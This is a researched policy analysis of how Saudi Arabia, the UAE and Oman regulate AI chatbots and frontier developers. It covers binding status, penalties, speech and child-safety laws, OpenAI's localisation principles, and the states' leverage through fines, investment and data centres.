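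A Saudi proposal would require developers to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). This is feasible for images. Text is usually watermarked by slightly shifting the model's choice of words to create a statistical pattern that a detector can find, but paraphrasing can destroy the pattern, and short answers contain too few words for a reliable signal. No chatbot company could fully comply with the rule if it were applied literally.

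It is unclear whether the draft policy would apply to foreign chatbots. A company that lists its app in the Saudi app store arguably publishes an application in the kingdom, even if it has no office there. But the Saudi data protection law has a clause explicitly covering companies abroad, and no such clause appears in the published summaries of the draft policy.

The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry in its database of national policies, listed Saudi Arabia's policy in September as binding but still under development. According to the entry, supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable later, so "binding" is better read as an intention. SDAIA would probably need a royal decree to attach new fines, since the data protection law required one, and there is no sign of such a decree.

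### Oman: a policy by circular

Oman launched its National Program for AI and Advanced Technologies in 2020 to diversify the economy by encouraging people to adopt and develop these technologies. Lawyers sometimes count such programmes as regulation. In *AI Legislative Guide*, Al-Harthi answers "Yes" when asked whether Oman has AI legislation, regulations or formal guidance, and then describes the programme.

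Oman's transport and communications ministry came closer to a set of rules in April 2025, when it issued the Public Policy for Safe and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems. It asks public and private organisations to check their systems periodically for accuracy, bias and harmful content, keep humans overseeing crucial decisions, and document how their AI works. According to Decree's *MTCIT Issues Public Policy for Ethical Use of AI* (2025), the policy borrows the EU AI Act's distinction between a provider, which supplies an AI system, and a deployer, which uses one. It does not adopt the Act's fines. Because the ministry issued the policy as a circular, it is not strictly binding on Omani or foreign companies. Trowers & Hamlins says the ministry and each sector's regulators are responsible for oversight, but they cannot impose penalties under the policy.

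In *Oman's National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, its commentary on the draft, Decree supports this restraint, arguing that unreasonable restrictions at this stage could deprive Omanis of the chance to experiment. The argument is fair for foreign providers, whom Oman would struggle to punish anyway, but weaker for local deployers. The ministry could enforce a binding duty on a Muscat hospital to evaluate its chatbot, and that duty would oblige the hospital to get test results from the supplier.

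Oman does not appear to be preparing an AI law. Trowers & Hamlins reviewed the country's AI and data rules in June 2026 and mentioned no bill. The review covers Royal Decree 50/2026, which created a special AI zone in Muscat with tax and customs incentives but contains no AI regulation. In March the ministry announced the results of a UNESCO assessment of how ready Oman is to govern AI. The report praised the country's foundations and pointed to the 2025 policy and the data protection law, according to Oman Observer (2026). UNESCO's recommendations could eventually lead to a law. For now, Oman seems to be adding AI to its existing laws, as it did when the September amendments to the data protection law defined automated processing. Those rules carry fines, unlike the AI policy.

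### Penalties, testing and incidents

The table leaves out the strategies, which set targets for governments. It includes the DIFC's Regulation 10 for comparison. "None reported" means published accounts of the instrument describe no such rule.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalties | General-purpose models | Testing before release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE charter, 2024 | Nobody | None | Only in general terms | Not required | Not required |
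| UAE decree-law on federal bodies, 2026 | Federal bodies and those doing their work | None reported | Only in general terms | Risk assessment before use | None reported |
| DIFC Regulation 10, 2023 | Companies under DIFC data law | Fines from $25,000 | Only in general terms | Certification for high-risk processing | Personal data breaches only |
| Saudi ethics principles, 2023 | Nobody | None | Only in general terms | Not required | Not required |
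| Saudi generative AI guidelines, 2024 | Nobody | None | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Saudi risk framework, 2026 | Nobody | None | Yes | Risk assessment, no model tests | Internal, as far as is known |
| Saudi draft Responsible AI Policy | Nobody yet; meant for public and private bodies | None reported | Only in general terms | Yes | None reported |
| Saudi media principles, 2026 | Apparently nobody | None reported | Yes, as generative AI | None reported | None reported |
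| Oman's AI policy, 2025 | Nobody | None | Only in general terms | Periodic evaluation, not binding | None reported |

The only AI-specific fines are for breaches of personal data rules in one district of Dubai, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). No instrument in force requires a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before offering it to people in the Gulf, or to tell a Gulf government when a model has done something dangerous. California, where most of these developers are based, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest ones to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a Saudi regulator would probably learn of the same incidents from the news.

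Of the missing rules, incident reporting would be the easiest to add. The Saudi data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, so their lawyers would be familiar with a similar notice for serious AI failures. It would also be little extra work for developers that already have to write the report for California.

### Promoting AI and policing it

In June 2026 SDAIA proposed an "AI First" policy to get public bodies to adopt more AI, as Akhbaar24 reported. Two weeks later it launched a framework to help the same bodies decide whether a system is too risky. SDAIA also enforces the data protection law. Trowers & Hamlins compares the new Emirati authority to SDAIA, and the two have a similar mix of roles. Oman's ministry does too, since it runs the AI programme, wrote the AI policy and issues the permits for health data.

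An agency whose minister judges it by investment and adoption has a reason not to look for problems. SDAIA also has a more specific conflict of interest, because it built the early versions of ALLaM, the Arabic model behind HUMAIN's chatbot. If that chatbot and ChatGPT both trained on users' health questions without explicit consent, SDAIA would have to judge both a product based on its own work and a foreign competitor's. It might be too lenient with HUMAIN or too harsh with the competitor, and outsiders couldn't tell because SDAIA doesn't name the organisations it punishes.

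Other countries have regretted letting one body both promote and regulate a more dangerous industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry until after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, doesn't see the two jobs as opposed. He said in September that governance was meant to keep up with innovation, not slow it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Supporters of a single body also argue that it avoids fragmentation. The OECD's entry on the Responsible AI Policy lists less fragmented oversight among the policy's aims, and oversight in the UAE was fragmented, with CMS counting four bodies that share responsibility for AI. Gulf states also have few officials who understand both machine learning and law, and Oman in particular might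 end up with two weak offices if it divided them.

The Saudi record only partly supports this reply. SDAIA enforces its data protection rules, and the UAE's separate data office never became operational, but a government can leave a merged authority idle too. SDAIA also hasn't prevented fragmentation. In the month SDAIA launched its risk framework, the communications regulator published its own AI guide for technology companies, which it describes as non-binding, and the National Cybersecurity Authority was consulting on AI security guidelines that cover generative and agentic AI (NCA, 2026). A company that wants to follow all the Saudi advice now has to reconcile at least three documents.

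Having one body both promote and regulate AI does little harm while it only writes guidance, and it probably helps, because the people promoting AI know how organisations use it. It does harm when that body has to decide a case against a company the government is trying to attract. The DIFC's commissioner works within an authority that competes for business, yet wrote the strictest AI rule in the UAE, so a conflict of interest doesn't always produce a timid regulator. But the DIFC's law also lets people sue in its courts if the commissioner does nothing. The federal government could easily copy that for the new Emirati authority, since it hasn't yet written the authority's enforcement rules.

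## Who decides what a chatbot may say, and to whom?

The company that makes a chatbot decides most of what it says to people in the Gulf. Oman, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no content law written for chatbots, but all three have speech laws broad enough to cover some chatbot answers. The UAE also has a new child safety law that lets officials block a foreign service. OpenAI says ChatGPT will tell users when local law makes the company leave something out of an answer. That promise covers the public version of ChatGPT, but probably not the separate version OpenAI was reportedly building for the Emirati government.

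### Speech laws that could cover an answer

These are the provisions that would most easily fit a chatbot's answer.

| Country | Provision | What it punishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Cybercrime law of 2021, Art. 25 | Publishing material meant to mock or harm the reputation of the state, its institutions or its founding leaders | Up to 5 years in prison and a fine of up to AED 500,000 ($136,000) |
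| UAE | Same law, Art. 52 | Spreading false news, or news that contradicts official announcements | At least 1 year and AED 100,000 ($27,000), doubled in a crisis |
| UAE | Same law, Art. 53 | Keeping illegal content available after an official order to remove it | AED 300,000–10 million ($82,000–2.7 million) |
| UAE | Same law, Art. 54 | Creating or modifying a bot to spread false news in the country | Up to 2 years, a fine of up to AED 1 million ($272,000), or both |
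| Saudi Arabia | Anti-cybercrime law of 2007, Art. 6 | Producing, preparing, sending or storing material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy | Up to 5 years, a fine of up to SAR 3 million ($800,000), or both |
| Oman | Cybercrime law of 2026, Art. 23 | False or malicious news intended to harm the state's prestige | Up to 3 years |

Article 54 of the UAE's law is obviously aimed at networks of fake accounts, though it sounds as if it were written for chatbots. If ChatGPT wrongly tells someone that a Dubai bank is about to fail, it has produced false news, but OpenAI didn't build it for that purpose. Article 52 is more awkward for a developer because a true answer can also contradict an official announcement. After a drone strike, for example, a chatbot that searches the foreign press might describe more damage than the government has admitted.

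Probably only a small share of the answers that could break these laws are political. Erotic fiction, jokes about religion and friendly advice to a gay teenager could count as harming public morals or religious values in Saudi Arabia. Medical answers can fall under the same rules. Doctors tell women who take mycophenolate for lupus to use reliable contraception, because the drug can cause birth defects. A developer's filter that removed contraception advice for unmarried users would withhold this essential advice from unmarried women taking the drug.

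### Who would be liable

The user is the easiest person to prosecute. If a man in Jeddah asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about a minister and posts it, he has published it, and it won't help him much that software wrote it. He may be liable even if he doesn't post it, because Saudi law covers producing and storing material as well as sending it.

In a literal sense, the developer also produces, sends and stores the poem. But most of these offences depend on intent, and the developer doesn't know what the answer will be until the model has written it. This defence gets weaker once an authority has complained. Under Article 53 of the UAE's law, ignoring a removal order is enough for a fine. That article assumes the illegal content is stored at an address where the company can delete it, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. To obey an order about a subject, the developer would have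 to filter the subject or retrain the model, and either change would also affect people asking harmless questions.

As with data protection, it is easier to enforce the rules against a local business that puts a chatbot on its website than against a developer in San Francisco. In the UAE, the business may also have to follow the media content standards, which bind anyone who practises media activity in the country and carry fines of up to AED 1 million for offending religious beliefs. An Emirati airline therefore has good reason to restrict its chatbot much more than OpenAI restricts ChatGPT. None of the three countries appears to have published a court decision about a chatbot's answer, so this analysis is based on the statutes.

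The authorities have also warned users. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval broke the content standards. Article 44 of the UAE's cybercrime law, which covers many deepfakes, punishes altering a photograph to defame someone with at least a year in prison. There is no sign that any of the three governments has acted against the maker of an image generator, or against AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Indonesia and Malaysia did act against an image generator in January 2026, when they temporarily blocked xAI's Grok over sexualised images of real people.

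### The UAE's Child Digital Safety Law

The UAE's president issued the *Federal Decree by Law No. (26) of 2025 Regarding Child Digital Safety* on 1 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave companies a year to comply, so their duties become enforceable on 1 January 2027 unless the Cabinet extends the period. The law covers internet providers and any digital platform used by children that operates in the UAE or is directed at users there. It defines a child as anyone under 18.

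It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a digital platform. The law defines a platform as an electronic means that enables interaction and communication "among users", and someone talking to ChatGPT is mostly talking to software. But the law's list of platforms includes websites, search engines and on-demand video, many of which don't connect users with each other either. The list also includes "smart applications" and isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could easily interpret it to include chatbots. It would also be strange to cover a podcast service but not an AI companion.

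If the law does cover chatbots, Article 7 prohibits the company from collecting or processing the data of a child under 13 unless it meets a set of conditions:

- A parent or other caregiver must give explicit, documented consent that the company can verify, and must be able to withdraw it quickly at any time.
- The company must explain its privacy policy in terms the child and the caregiver can understand.
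- Only authorised people may see the data, and only as far as the service needs.
- The company may not use the data for commercial purposes or targeted advertising.

Of these rules, the ban on commercial use matters most to AI companies. Training a model that a company sells looks like commercial use, so a parent's consent to the service would not let the company train on a ten-year-old's chats. The Cabinet can exempt educational and health platforms from Article 7, and a chatbot company with a tutoring mode would surely ask for an exemption. The rules partly fill a gap in the UAE's federal data protection law, which has no provision on children.

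Platforms must also check users' ages, with stricter checks for riskier services. A Cabinet resolution is supposed to sort platforms into classes and set the details for each. Baker McKenzie's *UAE issues new child digital safety law* describes the law as a high-level framework, with detailed compliance requirements still to come. Platforms must also use the most private settings by default, filter content, and let parents set daily time limits. OpenAI already has some of these measures. Its terms set a minimum age of 13, and since September 2025 parents have been able to link a teenager's account to their own and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

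Age checks can reduce adults' privacy. A woman who wants to ask about lupus and pregnancy may first have to prove that she is an adult. If she uploads her identity card, the company can connect her illness to her legal name, which it may not have known before. An outside service that confirmed only that she is over 18 would avoid this, but the law doesn't specify which method to use.

Article 10 lets the authorities block a platform partly or totally, a penalty that works even on a company with no office in the country. The data protection law has no such penalty. The Cabinet still has to issue the penalty schedule, but a block needs only the cooperation of local internet providers, which hold Emirati licences. The same article requires platforms to report harmful content to the authorities immediately and to supply information about the people involved. Content counts as harmful if it is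 published through a platform, may damage the values of children or society, and breaks the media standards. A chatbot's private answer to one teenager is arguably not published, but if the authorities disagreed, the company might have to report what teenagers ask it.

### The social media ban, and the rules next door

The UAE Cabinet has already written detailed rules for social media. Its June 2026 resolution bars children under 15 from creating or using personal accounts and allows those aged 15 to 16 only restricted access, according to Saseendran (2026), *UAE bans social media for children under the age of 15*. A parent's permission doesn't lift the ban. Platforms have up to 12 months to comply.

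The resolution could have covered chatbots by accident. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that it applies to social media platforms that let users create accounts, let them interact and share content, or use algorithms to select and rank content. ChatGPT meets at least the first of these criteria. The National's *UAE names online platforms included in under-15s social media restrictions* (2026) reports that the government published the names of the platforms a day later. Chatbots not on the list are presumably unaffected, even if children use them for the company and entertainment they used to get from social media.

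Saudi Arabia and Oman don't appear to have a comparable law on children's safety online. They rely on their data protection laws, which require a guardian to approve the processing of a child's data. Oman is stricter than the UAE in one respect, because the Emirati consent rule stops at 13, while Oman's covers any child, defined in Omani child law as anyone under 18, unless the processing is in the child's best interest. A chatbot company therefore usually needs a guardian's approval to process a 16-year-old's data in Muscat but not in Dubai. However, Oman's rule concerns only data, so it doesn't limit what the chatbot may say to the 16-year-old once the guardian has agreed.

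Saudi regulators can get companies to restrict features without a new law. In September 2025, after talks with the kingdom's media regulator, the games platform Roblox agreed to suspend its chat features there. The regulator could ask a chatbot company to suspend a companion mode or an image generator in the same way.

### The Emirati ChatGPT

Semafor reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials had reportedly described it as a version for the country's government. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might include content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

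The last claim comes from a single anonymous source and concerns what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. It is still plausible, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

OpenAI planned to *fine-tune* an existing model because training a new one would have cost far too much. In fine-tuning, engineers show a trained model many examples of the replies they want and adjust it until its replies resemble them. They can teach a dialect this way because the model's original training text already included some Emirati Arabic, and fine-tuning only has to make the model favour it. The same method can teach the model which account of a political event to give.

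Everyone else in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT. Where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI planned to adapt the answers and tell users it had done so. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might see a message that the request breaks local law.

There is no sign that OpenAI or G42 has released the government version since. Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026, but the state news agency's account, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), doesn't mention a ChatGPT adapted for the UAE. One agreement launches a project, which began with food imports, to have OpenAI's models check permit applications against government rules. That task doesn't require a model to follow a political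 line. Both that account and *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) report that officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it.

According to Essaid, the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, about when the Semafor report appeared. The adapted chatbot may have become the permit project, or ministries may be using it unannounced. Another of the November agreements could matter more to the public. Under it, Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years helping OpenAI bring its models to government, businesses and education in the UAE. If a school teaches with an adapted version, its pupils may not know that there is anything to compare it with, while an official who dislikes the government's chatbot can use another one at home.

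### What OpenAI says it will adapt

On the day of the Semafor report, OpenAI published its principles for *localisation*, or adapting a model to a country. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will state in each response what type of information was removed and why. It will also mark anything added. OpenAI's example was a pilot in Estonia, where a version for students follows the local curriculum.

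The principles build on the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The edition that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year has two sets of promises, and only one of them applies everywhere:

| OpenAI's promise | Public ChatGPT | Versions run by governments, schools, companies or outside developers |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, persecution or mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
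| No use for large-scale manipulation or for eroding civic participation | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Openness about important rules and adaptations | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Localisation can't override the Spec's main principles | Yes, except for legal compliance | Encouraged, not required |

OpenAI says the difference exists because such principles may not make sense for every customer, and people can always use the ordinary ChatGPT. This is reasonable for an airline's booking assistant, which shouldn't have to give balanced accounts, but less reassuring when the customer is a government. A ChatGPT that OpenAI adapts for Emirati ministries would fall in the right-hand column, so OpenAI's promise to mark omissions wouldn't clearly cover it. Critics could still argue that steering thousands of officials towards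 the monarchy's view is large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI prohibits everywhere. OpenAI could answer that a ministry's chatbot that repeats ministry policy serves the same purpose as a press office.

The exception for legal compliance is also wide when the law is vague. German law against Holocaust denial is fairly exact about what a developer must avoid, but much ordinary criticism could count as harming the state's reputation under Article 25 of the UAE's cybercrime law. OpenAI has to decide how much of that criticism to remove, and a cautious lawyer will remove more. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a list of the subjects it restricts in each country. Its principles also don't cover a government that bans the notices themselves, which one might do because every notice shows that the state censors something.

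In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI made a related promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. System messages are the instructions OpenAI adds to a conversation before the user's first question. The commitment is useful, but it does not cover fine-tuning, the method OpenAI planned to use for the UAE.

OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found the red-line principles, which contain all the promises in the table, unchanged. He also found that the new text puts more weight on "violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of the Spec's highest-ranking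 rules, which he thinks is a mistake. The previous edition already mentioned breaking laws there, so the change is one of degree, but it still matters in the Gulf, where the applicable laws include the ones on insulting the state.

### Self-determination or censorship?

A chatbot without localisation still has a cultural slant, because its developers trained it on mostly English text and staff in California chose how it should handle religion, sex and politics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* makes the same point. An Omani who asks how to divide her father's estate probably wants an answer based on Islamic inheritance law, so a government that requests such answers is asking for a better product.

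Companies also follow local speech laws in democracies. If OpenAI refused to do so in the UAE, the government could block ChatGPT, and some residents would move to DeepSeek, which avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors and doesn't explain why. Those residents would be better off with a ChatGPT that answers nearly everything and marks what it withholds.

These are good arguments for adapting a chatbot to local dialect, curriculum and clear laws. They don't justify making it follow a political line, because OpenAI can supply Emirati Arabic without one, much as it supplies Estonian lessons. It is also unclear whose self-determination a political line would serve, because nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners with no vote, and citizens can't vote the ruling families out. By contrast, a German who objects to the law on Holocaust denial can campaign for a party that would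 repeal it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes its programme for governments as "rooted in democratic values", although the UAE is an absolute monarchy.

A notice can alert users to a blocked answer but not to a slanted one. Suppose someone in Dubai asks why Ahmed Mansoor, the activist jailed in 2018, is in prison. ChatGPT might give the charges, the posts behind them and the criticism from human rights groups. Or a filter might block the answer and show a notice, which is easy because the software registers each time the filter acts. But a model fine-tuned on official accounts might say only that a court convicted him of spreading false information. Because nothing was removed from that answer, no notice would appear, and the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. OpenAI's principles prohibit such slanting in the public ChatGPT, but users have no way to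 check.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media. The same question can produce different answers, users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and people can run open models on their own phones. This will help a determined dissident but does little for most people, who use whatever chatbot is on their phone or their school's computers and don't try to get around its restrictions.

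### How to find out

No published test seems to have measured how chatbots answer questions about Gulf politics. In the closest study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl of Ghent University and colleagues asked more than a dozen models to describe about 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese, and then to judge how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the language of the question and with where the model came from. So a difference between ChatGPT's Arabic and English answers would not prove that OpenAI had changed anything for the Gulf.

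A useful test would have to separate language from location. Researchers could put the same 100 questions to ChatGPT from Dubai, Riyadh, Muscat and London, in both Arabic and English, and repeat each one 20 times because the answers vary, for a total of 16,000 answers. Readers who didn't know where an answer came from could check it against a list of basic facts. If the Arabic answers from Dubai left out facts that the Arabic answers from London included, and ChatGPT showed no notice, OpenAI would have broken its own rules. A university could do this in a few weeks and repeat it after each new model, but it couldn't test a version that only Emirati officials can open.

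## What do Gulf states have that frontier developers need?

Gulf states can offer large investments, electricity and government contracts to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Consumers in these states bring in comparatively little revenue, and the fines the states impose are too small to matter. The UAE has used its money and electricity to get chips, a data centre and local processing for its organisations. None of the three states appears to have used such assets to get better privacy or safety for people who use free chatbots.

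### When a company gives in

Leverage is a state's ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise do. A state can extract a concession when refusing would hurt the company more than complying and the state can bear losing the service. If it can't, the company can refuse and expect the state to back down.

A state's usual threat is to block the service. The company should comply if its loss from a block, multiplied by the chance that the state would impose one, is greater than its loss from complying. A block is more likely when residents have good substitutes for the chatbot. The loss from complying includes the effect of setting a precedent, since a company that deletes Omani chats faster at the Omani government's request should expect other governments to ask for the same.

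A state can also pay for what it wants. It then has to offer more than C, but it doesn't need a believable threat. Most of what the UAE has obtained looks more like a purchase than a concession under pressure.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the best-known theory of how one government's rules spread abroad. She named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and wrote a book about it in 2020. A company that has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its product. Bradford argues that this happens only when five conditions are all met: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, targets that can't move away, and a product that the company can't easily vary by country.

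| Condition | Oman | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Capable regulator | Weak, with no published penalties | Weak federally, better in the financial free zones | Partial, with at least 48 decisions |
| Strict rules | Strong on paper | Weak | Partial |
| Immobile targets | Strong for consumers | Strong for consumers, weak for investors | Strong for consumers, weak for investors |
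| Indivisible product | Weak for privacy, strong for model testing | Same | Same |

The three states together have about 51 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million. Saudi law applies to a company serving people in Riyadh wherever the company is based. Data centre investors can build elsewhere, so a state that courts them has a reason to keep its rules light.

The last row is the most awkward for Gulf regulators. Companies can adjust their privacy practices country by country, so a strict Omani privacy rule would probably change nothing outside Oman. A rule about testing models before release could affect users everywhere, but no Gulf state has one in force.

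Bradford also describes a legal version of the Brussels effect, in which governments copy EU law. The three Gulf data protection laws are examples, so these states mostly import rules through the effect.

### What the users are worth

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of September, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion. About half came from consumers, and it had more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's version of a Bloomberg report.

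OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for the Gulf, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes that everyone who uses AI uses ChatGPT and that one in ten pays $20 a month. The first assumption is too generous, and one in ten may be too low for the UAE, where incomes are high.

| Country | People aged 15–64 (approx.) | Share using AI | Revenue a year | Share of OpenAI's $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
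| Saudi Arabia | 25 million | 31.4% | $190 million | 0.4% |
| UAE | 9 million | 73.3% | $160 million | 0.3% |
| Oman | 3.7 million | 26.5% | $24 million | 0.05% |

People on the free version bring in much less. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026 and by August expected them to earn $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). If ChatGPT has around a billion users, that is about a dollar a year per user. A woman in Muscat who asks the free version about lupus brings OpenAI little revenue, though her chat may have some value as training data.

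These sums are small, but some of the things a state might ask for would also cost little. Suppose a proper consent screen and faster deletion for Omani accounts would cost OpenAI $2 million a year. With $24 million at stake, it should comply if it thinks the chance of a block is above about 8%. If Oman's ministry asked for something that cost $100 million, OpenAI would lose less by accepting a block. An extra month of safety testing before each release would probably cost more than all three markets are worth.

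The threat of a block also has to be believable. The UAE blocked WhatsApp calls for years, so it can tolerate losing a popular service. But nearly three-quarters of its working-age residents use AI, and Abu Dhabi is building public services on OpenAI's models. This heavy use makes the UAE a more attractive customer, but it also makes a block much more disruptive for the UAE itself.

Government contracts could matter more to developers than consumer subscriptions. Neither Abu Dhabi nor OpenAI appears to have published a price for the agreements they signed in November 2026. If the emirate bought 100,000 seats at $60 a month each, it would pay $72 million a year, nearly half of the estimate for all the UAE's consumers. A single large buyer can also demand terms that individual subscribers can't. So far, Abu Dhabi has obtained terms that cover its own data but not the public's.

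### Fourteen minutes of revenue

The maximum fine under Oman's data protection law and the maximum for a first violation in Saudi Arabia are both about $1.3 million. The UAE's federal law sets none. Anthropic's revenue in the table is its third-quarter figure of about $17 billion multiplied by four. 金融界 says the quarterly figure includes sales through cloud partners that OpenAI would count only in part.

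| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the latest pace | $50 billion | $68 billion |
| Time needed to earn $1.3 million | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| $1.3 million as a share of annual revenue | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |

The last row shows roughly what the EU could charge under its AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, so a fine imposed on OpenAI now would be based on its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The maximum would be about $390 million, still 300 times the Gulf figure.

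A fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. Suppose a consent screen that satisfied Saudi law would take $600,000 of engineers' time. Building it to avoid a $1.3 million fine would be worth the cost only if the chance of the fine were at least about 46%, and a company with no assets in the kingdom will estimate a much lower chance. If SDAIA counted each affected user as a separate violation, about 1,100 maximum fines would match the 3% in the table, but SDAIA has shown no sign of doing this.

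Blocking is a much stronger sanction than a fine. On the estimate above, a block would cost OpenAI more than the largest fine within three days in Saudi Arabia and after nearly three weeks in Oman.

### Investment without control

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, a technology fund that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded with G42. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX has invested in three competing frontier developers. It co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, joined the company's next round of $65 billion and bought more shares when it went public. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and joined xAI's $20 billion round. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion.

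Other Gulf funds have also invested in frontier developers. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. It also joined xAI's round in January 2026, as did MGX. HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX absorbed it.

Even so, Gulf money is only part of what these companies raise, and some need it much more than others. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so MGX's entire first fund would cover about four and a half quarters of losses at that rate. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A threat to withhold further investment would therefore worry OpenAI much more than Anthropic.

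This difference fits what the two companies have done in the Gulf. OpenAI lets Emirati organisations store chats and run models in the country. Anthropic took Gulf money too, but at the end of 2025 it had no regional option, and it doesn't appear to have announced one since. Two companies are too few to prove much, and OpenAI has another reason to offer local hosting because it has a data centre in Abu Dhabi to fill.

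Gulf investors get little formal control. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). On 19 November, when the shares closed at $97.17, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, just over 1% of the company's value. But one special share, held through a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except board elections, as Fortune reported in October 2026. A 2% stake would therefore give MGX about 1% of the vote on those matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors.

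Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through that share. Their control is a useful protection against Gulf governments shaping the company, but it also means a Gulf fund would have to persuade the founders, like anyone else, if it wanted Anthropic to test its models more carefully or stop training on consumers' chats by default.

Investment can still bring informal influence. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give investors some soft power. That power weakens once a company is listed, because it can then sell shares to almost anyone. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times, so Abu Dhabi's best chance to attach conditions to its money may be in the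 next year.

MGX has not obviously tried to attach conditions to its funding. When it joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, it said the money would support research into safety and interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. This described work Anthropic was already doing, not something it had to do to get the money.

### Electricity, land and Stargate UAE

The largest physical asset is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump unveiled it in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

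Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. G42 is building it at a cost of about $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. OpenAI promised that the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings for this first phase were complete. The buildings need working chips before they can go live, so the phase may only just meet its date.

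The 200 megawatts are useful to OpenAI but not decisive. The company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 and commitments for around 30 gigawatts over the following years. All of Stargate UAE would add about 3% to those commitments.

The Gulf's main advantages are that it can connect a huge site to power quickly and that the state will help pay for it. American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Cheap electricity matters less. A one-gigawatt cluster running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so saving two cents on each would be worth $175 million a year. If the cluster costs $30 billion, or $6 billion a year over five years, that saving is about 3% of its annual cost.

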